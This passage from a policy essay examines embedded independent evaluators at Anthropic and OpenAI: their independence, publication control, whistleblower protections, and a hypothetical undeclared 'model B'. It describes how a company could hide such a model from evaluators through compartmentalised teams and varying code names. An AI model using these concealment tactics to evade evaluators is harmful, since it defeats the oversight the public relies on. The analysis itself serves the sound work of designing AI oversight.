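Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and each company can decline to invite a critic back. NPR calls the resulting balance of power lopsided. Anthropic says that an evaluator must be economically and operationally independent of the company it evaluates. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, does not clearly meet that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

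METR is in a stronger position. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August and has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is decent evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but it doesn't show how the company would react to a METR finding that could block a release.

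Friendship may be a subtler problem than money. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, and a million documents are as useless to them as none. An evaluator who never met the staff would probably stay impartial but miss model B. Replacing some evaluators every year might help, although each new one would need time to learn where to look.

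Six people also can't read everything a frontier company produces. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up, and its findings will come from the areas it had time to reach. Chiodo wants an audit team to mirror the development team role by role, which would take far more than six people.

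This criticism is right about any general verdict on a company's safety, but it applies less to a specific question. Two or three people could compare the access lists with the declared models in a few days and repeat the comparison every month. They could not also assess each model's alignment, so the company and the evaluators would have to decide which question to answer first.

### Trade secrets and the right to publish

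The companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having employees observe evaluators at work. Such observation would make private interviews impossible, and an employee who knew about model B would be unlikely to mention it in front of a colleague.

METR has tried to meet this concern in other ways. Its researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to work on (METR, 2026). The six people at Anthropic also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic, but METR's people at Anthropic and at OpenAI can't freely compare findings as a result.

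The companies' fear has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding secrets from several frontier companies would be an attractive target.

The companies and the evaluators also argued over who controls what gets published. In June, METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Some contracts went further, including one seen by Reuters that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

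OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information from it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same.

In early October, both companies were still seeking strict control, which was at odds with Amodei's September essay saying that evaluators should publish "without editorial control". By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve full texts and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

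The METR terms that followed were an improvement on this, but they came only after public pressure, and no law prevents Anthropic from offering worse terms next year. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic, like Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Both arrangements exist because a large institution knows much more about its own risks than any outsider. The biggest difference is that a bank can't pick its examiners, keep them out of a department or end the visit. Under US federal law, obstructing a bank examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

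A manager who lied to METR about model B would not face that penalty. The lie might break a contract or violate SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. But METR couldn't compel the manager to answer, and could only publish what it knew or leave.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, because it can warn the public directly. Examiners' reports are confidential, so customers and investors don't normally see them.

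Legal powers and a permanent presence also do not guarantee success. In 2017, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, reviewed its own work at Wells Fargo, where staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for. Its examiners had known since 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints and had not followed them up properly. An evaluator who hears about model B needs a duty to investigate as well as the right to ask.

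A domestic law could give evaluators the powers they lack, and the one Amodei outlined in November would make their presence compulsory. Rival companies could write some of these powers into a contract, for example by treating a false answer to an evaluator as a breach. It is hard to imagine hostile states giving each other's evaluators an employee's access to their AI companies, because each government would assume that the other had sent spies.

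### How many people would have to know

A whistleblower can report what an evaluator never sees, but has to know both that model B exists and that it is undeclared. Perhaps only the few people who deal with the auditor know both.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows both facts has a 1% chance per year of reporting them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports B is then:

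| People who know both facts | Within four months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5% |
| 40 | 13% | 33% |
| 400 | 74% | 98% |

An agreement could use this by requiring the company to show its declaration to all its staff. Everyone who used B could then see that B was missing from it. With forty users, the chance of a report within a year would rise from 5% to 33%, and the requirement would take almost no effort to meet. It would also help honest companies, because someone would probably notice a model left off by accident.

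The people involved don't really act independently, though. If they all believe that B is harmless, or that a rival is cheating too, perhaps none of them will report B. If the company punishes one of them, the rest may keep quiet.

### Channels and protections

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone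 who uses it to report.

Most of the forty researchers would fall outside this definition because they build models and don't manage risks. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities, but breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal. If a company's safety framework included its promise to declare every model, however, hiding B would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it to the state with some protection.

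An embedded evaluator isn't on SB 53's list of people employees may report to. An engineer who told only METR about model B would have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover all employees of AI companies, as well as contractors, and protect reports about violations of federal law. It would also protect reports about failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had done nothing illegal. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and companies couldn't use employment contracts to take these rights away. The bill might protect embedded evaluators if they counted as contractors. But an employee who revealed that model B was missing from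 a voluntary declaration would still have to argue that the omission was dangerous.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They were Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all from its safety team. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

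The three warned in an open letter that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details of what the three shared.

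Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about an unlisted model would now have good reason to ask the legal department first. The company could reduce this worry by stating in writing that staff may tell embedded evaluators about any model, and that doing so never counts as mishandling information. Anthropic's rule that staff may treat METR's team like colleagues is close to this.

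Some employees have stayed quiet out of fear, but others have spoken out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in late September and publicly criticised the company's culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi counts him among a growing group of employees who have quit in protest.

But a company can arrange its work so that few people know enough to report anything. It can split B's users into small teams, give the model a different code name in each, and tell everyone that another department handles declarations. Companies also have legitimate reasons to divide teams, such as protecting their weights from spies, so an evaluator can't treat such secrecy as proof of an undeclared model. An evaluator who asks people in several teams the same questions might still piece together what none of them knew alone.

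Whistleblowers would be most valuable in an agreement between states, where inspectors have the least access, but they would also take the greatest risks. An engineer on a secret government project who reported an undisclosed model to a foreign inspector could go to prison for espionage. SB 53 would not help, and a treaty's whistleblower provisions would offer little protection if the engineer's own government was violating the treaty. Other countries could offer asylum, but the engineer would first have to leave the country, probably with family, and then convince officials who had good reason to suspect a planted informant.
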